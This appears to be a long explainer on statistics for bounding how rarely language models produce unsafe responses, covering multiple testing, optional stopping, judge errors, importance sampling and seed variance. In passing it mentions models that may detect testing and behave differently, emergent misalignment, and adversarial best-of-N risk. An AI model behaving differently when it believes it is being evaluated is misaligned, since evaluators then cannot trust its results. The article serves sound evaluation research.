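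Using a different prompt for every response doesn't guarantee independence either. A hundred prompts generated from one template may succeed or fail together. Larsen removed prompts whose text was at least 90% similar to an earlier one, but a filter like this would keep two requests for the same thing if they were worded differently.

Engineers who test software worry about another kind of dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely. A fault may corrupt the program's internal state, or a self-driving car may enter a stretch of road that it handles badly. Salako and Muhammad say that independence is "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao use a simple model of such dependence. Let λ be the probability that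 a failure directly follows another failure. The chance of n clean tests is then

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Consider a system that fails 1% of tests overall, where λ is the probability that it fails a test after failing the previous one. If λ is also 1%, the tests are independent, and the system passes all 299 tests 5% of the time. If λ is 50%, it passes them all 22% of the time, and if λ is 90%, 73% of the time. If λ is 100%, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so it passes them all 99% of the time, however many tests there are.

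Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who gives only a 5% probability to this kind of positive correlation. Under the worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, confidence in the system first rises with the number of clean tests, then falls towards zero. After a long enough clean run, the most likely explanation is that the tests can't reveal failures, perhaps because they are too easy or because the judge is broken.

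The fall to zero is an extreme result that depends on the worst-case prior and on the assessor ruling out a perfect system. Salako and Zhao report early signs that the effect is much weaker if the assessor gives perfection some probability. But the suspicion behind it is reasonable. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they find that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none, probably because isolated failures are evidence against strong clustering. An evaluator with a clean result can get some of the same reassurance by running the test on a model known to misbehave and checking that the model fails.

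### A separate bound for each prompt

An evaluator can bound the unsafe rate on one prompt by sampling many responses to it. Suppose a report does this for 100 forbidden requests and bounds each rate at 1% after 299 safe responses. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being false. If all 100 true rates were just above 1%, about five requests would still produce 299 safe responses by luck, and the chance of at least one false bound would be over 99%.

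The union bound limits the chance that any of several bounds is false. Let A<sub>i</sub> be the event that bound i is false, and let m now be the number of bounds. Then

$$\Pr(A_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }A_m)\;\le\;\Pr(A_1)+\dots+\Pr(A_m),$$

because a sample that makes several bounds false counts once on the left but several times on the right. If the evaluator computes each bound with δ/m in place of δ, the sum on the right is at most δ. This works even if the bounds depend on each other.

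For 95% confidence that the bounds for all 100 prompts hold, each bound needs 99.95% confidence. This raises the number of clean responses needed per prompt from 299 to 757. The requirement grows slowly with the number of prompts, and 1,000 prompts would need 986 responses each. The union bound is also nearly exact here. If the 100 tests were independent, a sharper formula would reduce the requirement by only three responses per prompt.

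The correction is unnecessary if the evaluator approves the system only when all 100 requests pass. In that case, 299 clean responses to each request are enough. A request with a true rate above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a system with any such request has at most a 5% chance of being approved. The correction is necessary when the evaluator relies on each bound separately, for instance by blocking the requests that failed and allowing the rest.

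*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies both rules to programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program proposes several edited versions of itself, and a version must meet every target in a set before it can replace the current one. The method divides the allowance for wrong acceptances among the versions, since any of them could pass by luck, but not among the targets. The rounds also share one overall δ, though not necessarily equally. If the program runs indefinitely, the first round could get half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on.

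### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different stages. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, all with a true violation rate of 1%, and runs a separate 299-sample test on each. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the developer releases a checkpoint that passed and reports "at most 1%, with 95% confidence", the statement leaves out the other 19 tests.

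The union bound would fix this with 597 clean samples per checkpoint, or 11,940 in total. Using fresh test data reduces the total to 6,279. The developer can use the 299-sample tests to pick a checkpoint, then run a new 299-sample test on that checkpoint alone. The bound then comes only from the new test, so a lucky result in the first round doesn't affect it. If the checkpoint fails and the developer moves on to the next one, the problem returns, and the developer has to divide δ among the retests.

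Selection effects show up in real training runs. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 runs. For each run, they chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on half of the test questions and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate on those questions, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half, a difference they couldn't distinguish from zero.

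The same thing happens when a developer keeps rewording a model's instructions until the score improves. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran automatic searches for better prompts on 11 open models. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions they had used to choose it, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference spreads its weight over several good prompts instead of taking only the best.

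A bias of one or two percentage points matters little for an accuracy score. The bias in a safety test may be smaller, because low violation rates vary less between samples than accuracy does. But even half a point would be serious when the target violation rate is 1%.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also select results from a single system by watching the test and choosing when to end it. Suppose the plan requires 299 samples with no violations, but a violation turns up. The evaluator extends the test to 473 samples, the right size for a test that allows one violation. After a second violation they extend it to 628, and after a third to 773. Each of these tests on its own would pass a system with a 1% violation rate at most 5% of the time. Together they give the system four chances, so it passes about 11% of the time, and with no limit on extensions it would eventually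 pass.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all true together with the stated confidence:

$$\Pr(U_n\ge p\ \text{ for every } n)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple way to build a sequence of bounds that lets the evaluator look after every response and stop at any point, for any reason. It applies the union bound to the looks, giving the bound after n samples an allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), so that the allowances add up to δ. This method uses more samples than necessary because it divides δ among a great many looks that can't change the decision. Combined with the exact formula, it would need about 1,845 clean responses to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. An evaluator who plans only four looks and gives each an allowance of δ/4 can pass a clean system at the first look, after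 437 responses.

More efficient sequences rest on an argument about betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the violation rate is 1% or more. Each clean response multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and each violation divides it by ten. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.99\times\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.01\times\frac{1}{10}=1,$$

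so the bet is fair, and at any higher rate the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that a gambler whose bets are fair or worse, and who can't go into debt, has at most a δ chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/δ. If the gambler's dollar reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator can therefore reject all rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, no matter how often they have looked.

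| Violations so far | Samples needed, size fixed in advance | Samples needed, betting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

With a fixed sample size, the evaluator must choose one row before the test, while the betting method allows all of them. A system with a true rate of 0.1% will always pass eventually, after about 445 samples on average. The multipliers come from comparing a 1% rate with a 0.1% rate, and the evaluator must also choose those rates before the test. To get an upper bound instead of a verdict on one target, the evaluator runs a similar bet against every candidate rate and keeps those that have not been rejected.

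Wang and colleagues use bets of this kind to save test runs. They tried their method on six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. It settled every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, with no wrong verdicts. Their guarantee covers only the fixed table of tasks, not new ones. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also develops confidence sequences for evaluating models. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a single prompt, sampling answers until it can show that the rate of false ones is above or below a limit.

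Bayesians see less need to account for the stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the Stopping Rule Principle, which holds that a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. The principle is correct, and if true violation rates follow the evaluator's prior, credible bounds will hold as often as stated under any stopping rule. But a regulator who wants to limit false approvals whatever the true rate is, including for the systems that a developer has tested most persistently, still needs a confidence sequence.

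Both approaches require a steady supply of comparable samples. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if testers choose items in response to earlier results or if the model changes during the test. A test that stops early may also have covered only the easy items if those came first. The testing software Inspect can shuffle the items, but doesn't do so by default.

### Violations that the judge misses

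If the judge catches only a share s of violations and raises no false alarms, the rate it reports has a true value of s × p. A bound U on the reported rate therefore gives

$$p\;\le\;\frac{U}{s}.$$

If a judge catches 80% of violations, 1,000 responses without a flag support a bound of 0.37%, instead of the 0.30% they would support with a perfect judge. To show that the real rate is below 1%, the evaluator must show that the flagged rate is below 0.8%, which takes 373 responses without a flag instead of 299. If the judge catches only half of violations, the evaluator needs about twice as many responses as with a perfect judge.

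The evaluator usually has to estimate s by giving the judge responses that people have already identified as violations. This estimate can also be wrong, so the evaluator has to split δ between two bounds. The evaluator computes an upper bound on the reported rate and a lower bound on s, each with an error probability of δ/2. By the union bound, both hold together with confidence 1−δ, and so does the bound obtained by dividing the first by the second.

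Suppose the judge flags none of 1,000 responses from the system and catches 90 of 100 known violations. At 97.5% confidence each, the reported rate is at most 0.37% and the judge catches at least 82% of violations, so the violation rate is at most 0.45% with 95% confidence. An unequal split of the 5% error probability gives a tighter bound here. If the evaluator allows a 4% chance of error in the first bound and 1% in the second, the result falls to about 0.40%. The evaluator must fix the split before seeing the results.

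False alarms matter less to the bound's validity, because they only make the system look worse. They can still make a low target impossible to meet, since a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses will flag 2% of a perfect system's responses. When there are few flags, people can check each one and discard the false alarms.

When there are too many flags to check, the evaluator can correct for both kinds of error. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the target rate ε into a target for the judge's reports:

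$$\varepsilon' = f + (s-f)\,\varepsilon,$$

where f is the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. They estimate s and f from a small set of human labels and lower the passing threshold to allow for errors in both estimates. When the judge is good enough, this gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. They also find a large gap between this method and an ideal version with exact knowledge of the judge's error rates.

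The method suits target rates like the 25% in one of their illustrations better than very low ones. If the target is 1%, a random set of 100 human-labelled responses will contain about one violation, far too few to estimate s. The passing threshold also relies on the normal approximation. If the judge catches the only violation in the set, the estimate of s is 100% and the formula adds no margin for its uncertainty. The same flaw makes the normal bound zero after a sample with no violations.

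An evaluator can collect known violations from other sources, such as older models or deliberate attacks. But those may be more blatant than the new system's, which would make the estimate of s too high. Reviewing a random sample of the responses the judge passed would avoid this problem, but it takes about as many human labels as a test without a judge.

Published figures for agreement between judges and people are a poor substitute for s, the share of violations a judge catches. If 1% of responses are violations, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time and catches none of them. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) more usefully reports errors in each direction. On 200 test outcomes, its judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, with eight errors in one direction and six in the other. The paper bounds how often an AI agent chooses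 its tools acceptably, and allowing for the judge's errors moved the 95% upper bound from 20% to 18% in one test and from 20% to 15% in another. In Larsen's study, two AI judges agreed on 89% of the responses both labelled. For one model, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels was 32% according to one judge and 27% according to the other.

### When real use differs from the test

A bound applies only to the evaluation distribution. Suppose 1% of users write in a language the test didn't include, and the system violates the rule every time they do. If it never violates the rule in the tested languages, the bound will approach zero as the sample grows, while the rate in use stays at 1%. Choosing a smaller δ and collecting more samples doesn't help, because the new samples come from the same incomplete distribution.

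If the evaluator can divide inputs into classes and knows how common each class is in use, reweighting gives a valid bound. Bishop and Povyakalo work this out for tests with no failures. Let n<sub>i</sub> be the number of tests in class i, w<sub>i</sub> the share of that class in real use, and q<sub>i</sub> its unknown failure rate. A clean result limits the failure rates to combinations that satisfy, to a cautious approximation,

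$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\delta).$$

The failure rate in use is the sum of w<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>. In the worst case, all the failures fall in the class that is most common in use relative to its number of tests, which gives

$$U=\max_i\left(\frac{w_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\delta).$$

If the test has the same mix of classes as real use, the bound is the usual ln(1/δ)/n. If not, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test. That factor is the same at every confidence level.

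In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes and give a 95% bound of 0.1%. One class has just six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class made up 10.2% of real use, its share would be 51 times as large as in the test, and the formula would give a bound of 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%, because six clean tests only show that the class fails less than 39% of the time, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%.

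Evaluators can remedy this by testing rare classes more than their expected share. With 300 extra tests in the neglected class, the bound under the new mix is 0.22%. With 300 extra tests in every class, the original 0.1% bound holds even if the share of any class rises by up to ten percentage points. An evaluator who is unsure about future use can run the extra tests in every class before the system is released, which makes the test 50% longer.

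Reweighting works only if the mix of inputs within each class is the same in the test as in use, and if every class appears in the test. Nuclear engineers can list the accidents a protection system must handle, but the requests people make of a chatbot are much harder to list, and some users will search within a class for wording that makes the system behave unsafely. A class with no tests adds its whole share of real use to the bound, so if 1% of requests are of an untested kind, the bound can't fall below 1%. Language models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which reweighting can't correct.

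## Bounds for violations too rare to appear in the sample

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a violation rate of one in a million means about 2,500 violations daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, ordinary sampling needs about three million responses without a violation. Several groups have developed ways to assess such low rates with far fewer samples, but most of these methods provide no confidence level, and the others change what the confidence level covers. Most of the work concerns the violation rate on a single fixed prompt.

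### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws responses from a second model that breaks the rule often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. Statisticians call the second model the proposal. Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, let Q(x) be the same probability for the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x a violation and 0 otherwise. After n draws from the proposal, the estimate is

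$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The ratio P/Q is the weight of a response. A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, so an evaluator with access to both models can compute the weights exactly. The average of the estimate over many repetitions is

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)=p.$$

Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, as long as the proposal can produce every violation that the tested model can.

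Suppose a model breaks the rule once in 10,000 responses, and a proposal makes every violation 5,000 times as likely, so that half of the proposal's responses are violations. Among 500 responses from the proposal, about 250 are violations, each with a weight of 1/5,000, which gives an estimate of about 0.01%. The standard error is 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million responses for the same precision.

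Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built proposals for importance sampling by shifting a model's internal activations. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, and first sampled 10,000 responses to each request directly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most probable next token. Within 10,000 sampled responses, it answered 74% harmfully at least once. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

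The direct estimates are a weak check at such low rates. If the true rate is one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples contain no violations 37% of the time. The main comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no violations. One reported estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm. A paraphrase of that request with no adversarial intent had an estimated rate of 0.15%, so a very low rate for one wording gives little assurance about the next user's wording.

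### Why the error bars can mislead

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose again that the true rate is 0.01%, but that a tenth of the violations are blatant and the rest are subtle. The proposal produces blatant violations in half of its responses, but it produces subtle ones at the same rate as the tested model, 0.009%.

About 96% of the time, a sample of 500 responses from the proposal contains no subtle violation. The evaluator sees about 250 blatant ones with equal, tiny weights and gets an estimate of about 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.0009% to 0.0011%. In the other 4% of runs, a subtle violation with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the estimate is correct on average, but the "95%" interval contains the true rate only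 about 4% of the time.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the proposal's violation rate, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different violations. If it makes them all more likely by the same factor, χ² is zero. In the example with two kinds of violation, r is about a half but χ² is about 4,500, so the true standard error is more than four times the rate being estimated. The evaluator can estimate r well from the sample, but nearly all of χ² comes from responses that the proposal hardly ever produces.

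Yang and colleagues train the proposal by adjusting the model's weights, and penalize it for concentrating on a few kinds of violation. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events in two fairly small models, choosing events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events.

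That factor of 16 describes events whose probabilities the researchers already knew, so it is not a confidence statement. It may not hold for a new kind of violation, which the proposal might amplify less evenly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method on a small story-writing model. For one story opening, the rate of toxic continuations was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, a reference figure based on only 13 toxic stories among about a million. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, importance sampling gave an average estimate of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have been more precise by this measure, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. But it would have found no violations in 84% of runs, while importance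 sampling returned zero in only 11%.

In a test on an eight-billion-parameter model, the reference rate was 0.25%, and importance sampling gave more than twice that. Its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted violations that would carry the same information, averaged 1.00. The proposal broke the rule in only 0.4% of its responses, so the error probably came from a badly tuned proposal, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. The estimate can also be wrong when the effective sample size is large. In the example with two kinds of violation, the effective sample size is usually about 250 while the estimate misses nine tenths of the rate.

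Liu and colleagues' own method samples only from the tested model. At several points during generation, it groups the unfinished responses, copies some of those that look likely to end in a violation, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability, which makes this estimate unbiased too. On the same story opening, the best version of the method was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Their only support for confidence intervals is a proof that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. In the story-opening test, the standard deviation was still 1.5 times the average, so a normal interval would have reached below zero.

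### What it would take to keep the confidence level

An evaluator could get a valid confidence bound from importance sampling by proving that the proposal makes every possible violation at least M times as likely as the tested model does. The tested model's violation rate would then be at most 1/M of the proposal's rate, which the evaluator can bound with the exact formula. If M is 5,000 and 500 responses from the proposal contain no violations, the 95% bound is about one in 800,000. But nobody knows how to prove this for a language model, because the proof would have to cover violations that no one has seen.

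The evaluator can also mix the two models. If each whole response is drawn from the tested model with probability one half and from the proposal otherwise, no weight can exceed 2. This rules out extreme weights but doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. The proposal might never produce some violations, so only the half of the sample drawn from the tested model could contain them. A valid 95% bound from n responses therefore can't be much lower than 6/n, twice the bound from ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues instead mix the models at every token, which ensures that the proposal can produce anything the tested model can. But with equal shares, the limit on the weight doubles with each token, reaching about 10³⁰ after 100 tokens.

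### Extrapolating from a test to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the violation rates of individual prompts. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest rates, and the worst of 100,000 prompts is usually worse than the worst of 1,000. They forecast how much worse by converting each prompt's rate p<sub>i</sub> to a score,

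$$\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

which rises with the rate. For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score ψ falls along a straight line, c − sψ. They fit c and s to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then (ln n + c)/s, and converting it back gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest rate is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a rate of about 1.7%. This forecast is sensitive to the few data points used to make it. If the highest rate had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast would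 be 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on questions about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the results for much larger sets.

| Quantity forecast | Prompts in the larger set | Average error in powers of ten | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of any prompt | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 50 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold rate | up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 6 |
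| Chance of at least one violation | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 20 |

These errors are large, but the rates span dozens of orders of magnitude. A simpler forecast based on a log-normal distribution did worse on all three. For most of these tests, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the forecasts of the highest rate were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

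The forecast has no confidence level, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. It underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, so it would have failed that often as an upper bound. A standard regression interval would account for the scatter of the ten points, but not for the possibility that the line bends beyond them. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes a violation, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no such prompts, in which case its ten highest scores would carry no information about them. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, since the maximum of many independent draws often follows one of three known distributions. But the choice among the three is an assumption, and nobody has checked the forecasts at the scale of billions of prompts.

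Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolate to more attempts per request, rather than to more requests, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that violation rates across requests follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The share of requests that produce no violation in N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N<sup>−a</sup>. If 40% of requests have produced none after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 16% will still have produced none after 1,000.

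Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The method has confidence intervals, but they cover only the uncertainty in a and b and assume that the beta distribution is right. The forecast depends on how many requests have rates well below 1%, and 100 attempts provide little information about those requests, so the forecast has to rely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

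### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the tested model with a less safe version of it. At each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities. They measure the violation rate at blends where violations are common, then extend the trend to the tested model. Once the rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the tested model's share of the blend grew. If the rate is 10% at a share of 0.5 and 1% at a share of 0.6, extending the line gives a rate of one in a million at a share of 1, which is the tested model alone. A slope 10% steeper would make the forecast about three times lower.

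They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests that had produced no violations in 100 responses. The task was to identify which of these requests would produce at least one violation in 100,000 responses. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling used the less safe model directly as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

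This comparison scored each method by the chance that it ranks a request with violations above a request without any. The score measures only ranking, so a method whose estimates were all 1,000 times too low would score just as well. It is useful for deciding which requests to test further, but is only weak evidence of an upper bound's accuracy. Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings. As with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, δ can account for noise in the measured points but not for an error in the assumed trend.

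### A bound on the time to the first violation

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attaches a confidence level to a different claim, a lower bound on how many responses a user can draw to a prompt before the first violation. If a prompt produces no violation within its sampling budget, the evaluator knows only that the first one comes later. The same problem arises when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, and statisticians have long handled such data with survival analysis.

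The method starts with a model trained to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many responses must be sampled to get the first violation. These predictions may be poor, so the evaluator corrects them using a separate set of calibration prompts, a technique called conformal calibration. The evaluator sets a sampling budget for each calibration prompt before seeing any responses, and some budgets are zero. The evaluator then estimates how often the predicted bounds are too high, giving more weight to prompts that had a smaller chance of getting a sufficient budget, and picks the least cautious setting whose estimated error rate is at most α, such as 10%.

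Let X be a new prompt, T the number of responses up to and including its first violation, and L(X) the bound. The aim is

$$\Pr\big(T\ge L(X)\mid \text{data}\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha,$$

with probability at least 1−δ over the data. The inner probability is over a new prompt drawn from the same population and the responses the model then gives to it. The outer probability is over the prompts and responses used to build the bound. Davidov and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, in which the coverage can fall short of 1−α by a margin that depends on the number of calibration prompts and the largest weight. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage for a 90% target is about 87% if no weight exceeds 1, but only 72% if weights can reach 10.

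The guarantee holds for any language model, no matter how poor the initial predictions are, and even if responses to the same prompt depend on one another. But the 90% coverage doesn't apply to each prompt individually. If 90% of users' prompts are harmless, the bounds could be true for all the harmless prompts and false for every dangerous one. Davidov and colleagues warn that users can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% coverage among them, a problem that also affected the imagined assessor's clean results.

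A test of the method used about 99,000 sentence openings. A small Llama model completed them about 30 million times in all, and a toxicity classifier judged the completions. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget. A simpler way of setting the budgets gave invalid bounds when samples were scarce.

The method needs fewer samples because it pools information across prompts, but it still can't show how rare very rare violations are, because it caps every bound. In this experiment the cap was below 2,400 responses. For a prompt with independent responses and a violation rate p, the largest bound that holds 90% of the time is about 0.105/p. With a cap of 2,400, the method therefore can't distinguish a prompt with a rate of one in 23,000 from one with a rate of one in a billion.

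### Certain bounds from the generation tree

A language model's possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations to guide a search of this tree for harmful branches, then add up the probabilities of the ones they find. The sum is a lower bound on the true violation rate because any harmful branches they missed could only add to it. This bound is certain, so it needs no δ, and poor guidance can lower it but can't make it invalid.

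The lower bound is guaranteed only if, once a partial response counts as a violation, nothing that follows can change the label. A list of banned words meets this condition. A judge that evaluates the whole response might not, since it could label a response safe despite a bad opening if the model then corrects itself. Adding the full probability of all responses with that opening would overstate the violation rate, and the lower bound could be false.

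In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues gave ordinary sampling and the tree search about 1,000 tokens each. Sampling produced only about 12 full responses, all of them clean, which gives an upper bound of 26.4% at 95% two-sided confidence. The lower bound from the tree was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a temperature of 1.0 and 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at 0.4, so the true rate could lie anywhere in a range of 13 orders of magnitude at the higher temperature and 33 at the lower. More sampling would quickly reduce the upper bound, to 0.37% after 1,000 clean responses, but the lower bounds don't show how much further it could fall.

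In another of their experiments, the lower bound reached 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. That proves the model would break the rule, as their judge defined it, at least 1,300 times on average in a billion responses to that prompt. Twelve clean samples could not have shown this. The search also yields examples of the violations, which developers can use to retrain the model.

An upper bound can also hold with certainty. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method that keeps both a lower and an upper bound while it expands the tree, and the gap between them never widens. The upper bound is one minus the total probability of the responses already known to be safe. Lowering it is much harder than raising the lower bound, because a harmful opening makes every response that begins with it harmful, but a response with a safe opening can't be counted as safe until it is complete. Suppose the most likely response to a prompt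 has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%. Its total probability is about one in 38,000, and every other response is less likely. To prove an upper bound of 1%, the evaluator would have to check at least 37,000 complete responses, whereas 299 samples without a violation are enough for the same bound at 95% confidence.

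## Averages and standard deviations over random seeds

The bounds so far describe one finished model. If a developer trains the model again with the same code and data but a different random seed, the new model may break the safety rule more or less often. Papers about training methods therefore usually report results from several models, one per seed, as "mean ± something". The number after the ± can be any of several quantities, and none of the usual ones bounds how often a particular model misbehaves.

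The choice of seed can change the outcome of a safety experiment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for this, with several seeds and more than a million responses. Two of the 12 became misaligned consistently across seeds, while the other ten did so with only some seeds or none.

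### What a seed changes

A seed sets the starting point of a program's random number generator, which fixes every random choice that follows. In training, these choices include the starting values of the network's weights and the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, they also include the actions the model tries, so the seed affects the data the model learns from. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the starting weights to nature and the stream of data to nurture.

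In an evaluation, the random seed determines which test inputs the program picks and which responses the trained model gives. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* used five evaluation seeds of 200 trials each and pooled the 1,000 outcomes to compute one Clopper–Pearson interval. Pooling was valid because the trials were independent and all tested the same system. Pooling outcomes from five training seeds would be wrong because each seed produces a different model with its own violation rate.

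### The same five results with two different error bars

Suppose a developer trains five models with different seeds and tests each one in 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one complete run of a task. The models produce 0, 1, 2, 3 and 34 violations, so their observed violation rates are 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 3.4%. The limit on the violation rate is 1%.

The mean is 0.8%, which meets the limit, but none of the five models has a rate close to that. Four are far below it, and the fifth has a rate more than three times the limit. Chance can't explain the fifth model's result, because a model with a true rate of 0.8% would produce 34 or more violations in 1,000 episodes less than once in a billion tests.

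Summaries that resist outliers don't show the bad model at all. The median is 0.2%, and so is the mean without the highest and lowest results. Some researchers recommend a similar average, the interquartile mean, for experiments with few seeds. Patterson and colleagues object that it can leave out failures that readers need to know about. They ran DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, on a range of simple tasks, and a few of the trained agents failed catastrophically in nearly all of them. In a simulated cliff world, some agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately every time.

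The standard deviation (SD) measures how much individual results differ from one another:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where x<sub>i</sub> is the result for seed i, x̄ is the mean and n is now the number of seeds. For the five models it is 1.46 percentage points. The standard error (SE) measures how much the mean would differ between repetitions of the whole experiment, each with five new seeds. It equals s/√n, which is 0.65 points here.

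A paper could therefore report either "0.8 ± 1.5%" or "0.8 ± 0.7%". The training method looks erratic in the first and fairly steady in the second. Neither shows that one model in five is far over the limit. The range based on the SD also extends down to −0.7%, which is impossible for a rate, because the ± sign suggests that results are spread evenly around the mean. Here, four results are a little below the mean and one is far above it.

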